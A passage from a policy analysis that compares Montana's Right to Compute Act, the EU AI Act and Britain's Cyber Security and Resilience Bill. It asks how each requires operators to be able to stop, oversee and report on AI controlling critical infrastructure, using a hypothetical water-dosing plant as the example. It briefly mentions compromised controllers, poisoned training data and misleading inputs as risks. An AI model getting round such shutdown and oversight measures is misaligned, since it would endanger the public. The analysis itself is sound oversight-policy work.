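The rate of dangerous commands is probably the easiest number to estimate more accurately, because a limiter can log every one it blocks. If 43 plants like the invented one kept such logs for a year and each saw about one dangerous command, their average would be accurate to within about 30 percent. That assumes dangerous commands occur independently at each plant, which they wouldn't if all the plants ran the same model through the same storm. To find the intruder's share, investigators would also have to trace where each command came from.

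## What the law should require

A law can make utilities adopt more protection than they would choose by requiring an off switch for the AI, a written plan for managing its risks, or proof that the plant performs well enough. Montana's legislators first proposed requiring an off switch but settled on requiring a plan. The EU AI Act combines all three requirements.

### An off switch, a plan or proof of performance

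The best argument for requiring a shutdown capability is that someone has to build it before an emergency. For example, nobody can fit hand controls to a pump while it is overdosing a town's water. PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, made this argument to the MPs examining Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It also asked for a duty to have a fallback, because an operator without one has a reason to keep a compromised AI running rather than cut off the service. An inspector can easily check such a requirement, but it will do little good at the hypothetical dosing plant unless it also covers what the pump does once the AI is off.

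Plants differ too much for a single rule, and a risk plan lets the operator, who knows the process, choose measures that suit it. A plan can also cover problems that an off switch can't solve, such as a supplier going out of business. But an operator can write a plan and never use it. According to written evidence on the British bill, published by UK Parliament, organisations with thorough policies and certificates still suffer long disruptions, often because they have never tested their plans from end to end.

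The argument for requiring demonstrated performance is that people need safe water, and that result matters more to them than the particular switch or document behind it. The law sets the result and engineers decide how to reach it. Functional safety standards already do this when they cap a trip's probability of failure on demand. Nobody can demonstrate a very low accident rate by running the plant, but a regulator could set targets for things that people can test, such as how often the trip fails or how long staff take to restore a safe dose without the AI.

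If an inspector switches off the AI once, without warning, at each of 43 similar plants, and the staff restore a safe dose in time at every one, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that staff would fail to do so in fewer than about 7 percent of such switch-offs. That is useful, but visits on calm days wouldn't show how the staff would cope in a storm.

### Montana's change of mind

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is mostly about protecting people's freedom to own and use computers. It was the first state law of its kind, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). One section covers AI-controlled infrastructure, and it changed almost completely between the bill's introduction on 24 January 2025 and the governor's signature on 16 April. An intermediate version of the bill shows the old and new wording together.

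| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI system that controls all or part of a critical facility | Only "critical" AI, which makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one |
| Stopping the AI | The operator must be able to disable its control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Harm from stopping | The operator must consider disruption, as appropriate, when carrying out a full shutdown | No requirement |
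| Running without AI | The operator needs a fallback and a plan for redundancy | No requirement |
| Risk policy | The operator must put it into practice, review it every year and test it | The operator must write it after deployment, and it must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework |

The bill as introduced would have required a shutdown capability, a fallback and a yearly review in one short section, which is close to what resilience engineers recommend. Its main weakness was the phrase "reasonable amount of time", because at the dosing plant half an hour might be soon enough but two hours too late.

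The bill's texts show the change but not the reason for it. The sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, requested the amendment himself, so opponents did not force it on him in a vote. A plausible explanation is that the Act allows government restrictions on computing only if they are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored", and a shutdown mandate is itself a restriction. But the original bill had the same limit and listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as an example of a compelling government interest, so whoever drafted it evidently thought a mandate was compatible with the limit.

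The change met little opposition in the state senate. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) records a committee vote of 13 to 0 for the amended bill and a full Senate vote of 50 to 0, then a closer House vote of 61 to 38. LegiScan and Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still list the law under a title about "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", so someone who read only the title would think Montana had a shutdown law.

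PauseAI UK's main criticism of the British bill applies equally to Montana's Act: nothing in it requires the means of disabling an AI to exist before a crisis. The Act also lets operators write their policy after deployment. Many of the failures that HSE studied were built in before operation began, so a policy written afterwards comes too late to prevent them cheaply. The law should require a policy before deployment, which operators can revise once they have seen how the AI behaves.

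The enacted section also has gaps that a utility's lawyers would notice quickly:

- It sets no deadline for the policy, names no regulator to read it and provides no penalty for not having one.
- It does not define a "consequential decision". The term usually refers to decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan or a job, so a chlorine dose might not count.
- It exempts AI meant for a "narrow procedural task", which a vendor could say describes dosing.
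- It exempts most language-model assistants, if they have an acceptable-use policy that bans unlawful content.
- It accepts any plan that the operator has prepared under federal requirements.

It also refers operators to an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard. This is presumably a typing error for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and it was still in the bill when the governor signed it.

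### NIST's voluntary framework

The other framework that Montana names is the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It recommends that an organisation have a way to override or deactivate an AI system that isn't performing as intended, and decide who is responsible for doing so. A Montana utility that followed the framework would therefore have the off switch that legislators removed from the bill. But the Act only requires the utility's policy to consider such guidance, so the utility could still reject the recommendation.

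NIST's framework covers every kind of AI, so it gives little help to an engineer deciding how fast a pump should return to manual control. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile adapts the framework to one field, but a concept note only proposes what the profile should contain, so a utility can't yet comply with the profile. Even a finished profile would be voluntary, like the joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners. It could still matter, because Montana's Act refers to the latest version of the framework, and a court deciding whether a policy was "reasonable" might look at NIST's recommendations for infrastructure.

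### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes requirements of this kind on AI that it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, this covers AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. The Act gives water pressure monitoring as one example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

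A demand forecast or a maintenance planner would usually fall outside this category. The dosing controller is harder to classify. Its failure can poison people, which fits the definition. But the Act's introductory notes describe safety components as protecting infrastructure or people without being necessary for the system to function, and this plant needs a controller to dose its water. A vendor who wanted to avoid the rules could argue that the AI is ordinary control equipment. It would be strange for the law to cover an AI that monitors for overdoses but not one that can cause them.

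For high-risk systems, the company that supplies the AI has to meet several requirements:

- **Risk management.** It must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system against thresholds that it set beforehand. This work continues for as long as the system is in use.
- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.
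- **Accuracy.** The instructions must state how accurate the system is and how the supplier measured this.
- **Robustness.** The system must cope with errors and faults, for which the Act suggests backups or fail-safe plans.
- **Cybersecurity.** The supplier must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model, among other attacks.

The reference to a safe state makes this requirement better than one for a bare off switch. But it applies only to the AI system, and a supplier in another country may not know what a particular plant does when the AI halts. The utility's own duties include assigning trained people to oversee the AI, monitoring it and keeping its logs for at least six months. If the utility has reason to think the AI is dangerous, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. The utility would be wise to work out beforehand how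 to suspend a dosing controller without leaving the town short of chlorine.

For these infrastructure uses, the supplier assesses its own compliance before selling the system, with no outside examiner. National authorities can later demand the supplier's documents and investigate. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

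None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and pressure equipment, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

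A system already on the market before the start date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private utility could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and run it for years outside the Act. It is unclear whether retraining the controller every three months would count as a significant design change, and disputes over this could be expensive.

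### Britain's bill and the amendment on AI incidents

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill regulates the security of essential services, whatever technology they use. Regulations from 2018 already require operators of services such as energy and drinking water to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to their networks. The bill extends these rules to more companies and tightens incident reporting. An operator would have 24 hours after becoming aware of a serious incident to send a first notification and 72 hours to send a fuller report, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Operators would also have to report significant security breaches that haven't yet disrupted the service.

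These deadlines are much shorter than the 15 days in the US kill switch bill. The EU AI Act will allow two days to report an AI incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. An intrusion that has reached the trip's program but hasn't yet affected the pump would probably be reportable under the British bill but not under the EU AI Act.

The maximum fine, currently £17 million, would become the greater of £17 million and 4 percent of global turnover, according to Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. This would raise the maximum only for companies with a global turnover above £425 million. Regulators would also get powers to look for weaknesses before an incident, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament*.

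There has been a dispute since early 2026 over whether the reporting rules should single out AI. The original tests for a serious incident concern its effects, such as how many people it affected and for how long. PauseAI UK objected that a new kind of AI failure would be recorded as an ordinary outage, and that the same model might then fail in the same way at another plant. It wanted operators to report new AI failures even when a safeguard had prevented harm. At the dosing plant, that would include the first time the limiter blocked a dangerous dose. It also wanted the technical details to reach AISI within 72 hours.

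An MP tabled amendments in almost the same words, and a committee debated them on 5 February. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would give undue priority to one source of risk (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The committee let the amendments be withdrawn.

The government's position changed considerably in the following months. In August it was considering a ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). By early September it had broadened the test for reportable incidents (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On 12 October Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*) told Parliament that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-driven attacks and loss of control, including how operators could identify and report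 near misses. This covers much of what he had declined to write into the bill in February.

The resulting amendment came on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would enable the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, but that the detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation after an industry consultation. An operator therefore can't tell from the amendment which near misses it would have to report.

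Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause covers much more than incident reports. Smith argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse, and that a developer could fall under the law merely because an energy company used its model. Smith also complains that the government added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it.

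The complaint about scrutiny is fair, particularly since so much depends on rules that nobody has written yet. Smith's worry that regulation will slow British access to the best models is harder to assess. The article cites research that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, but that figure predates the clause and doesn't measure what the clause would add. There is also a good reason to cover suppliers, because a waterworks that buys an alarm assistant can't inspect the model inside it. A rule that applied only to the waterworks would miss the company that can fix problems with the model.

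The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reports that the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Even after the bill passes, the AI rules will have to wait for secondary legislation. As introduced, the bill contained neither a duty to be able to disable an AI nor a duty to be able to run without it, the two things PauseAI UK thought most important.

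### What an inspector could check

An inspector can verify a rule most easily if it describes something that happens at the plant. The table compares how easily an inspector can verify each rule, using the dosing plant as the example.

| Rule | What an inspector could do | How an operator or supplier could comply on paper alone |
|---|---|---|
| Montana, as introduced: return to human control | Switch off the AI and time the return to a safe dose | Claim that a slow return is "reasonable" |
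| Montana, as enacted: risk policy | Ask to see the document | Copy a template that mentions NIST |
| EU: stop function | Use it in a drill and watch the pump | Describe it in the manual but never let staff practise |
| EU: accuracy | Compare the stated figure with the plant's logs | Measure accuracy only in mild weather |
| EU: risk management | Repeat the supplier's tests | Choose thresholds that are easy to meet |
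| UK: incident reports | Compare the reports with the plant's logs | Avoid looking for incidents, and so never become aware of one |

Montana's original bill compares well with the other rules in the table. If it had set a fixed time instead of a "reasonable" one, it would have given inspectors a simple test with a clear result. The enacted version is the only rule that an operator could satisfy without changing anything at the plant.

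Drills have limits as a way of enforcing the law. An inspector can safely switch off the AI at a waterworks with a full tank, but switching off the controls of a live grid could cause the blackout that the rule is meant to prevent. On a grid, the inspector would have to test one battery or substation at a time, or use a simulator, and would learn less about what happens when every site loses its AI at once.

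Incident reports cover only what the operator chooses to look for. An inspector could check them against the limiter's log of blocked commands. But if regulators fine operators for what the log contains, operators will log as little as they can. They will probably report more near misses if the law rules out penalties for honest reports.

Nobody has yet enforced any of these rules against an infrastructure operator over its use of AI. The EU's duties haven't taken effect, and the British bill hasn't passed. Montana's Act has been in force since April 2025, but it doesn't require operators to send their policies to anyone, so there is no count of how many have written one. New York's order for an inventory of utilities' AI suggests that regulators may not know whom to inspect.

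Conventional cybersecurity provides some evidence of how enforcement might go. North American power companies have had to follow mandatory security standards for years, and in 2019 the body that enforces them announced a $10 million penalty against one group of companies for 127 violations, many of them long-running. Auditors can evidently find breaches of technical rules in a control room, but a company can break those rules for a long time before anyone makes it stop.
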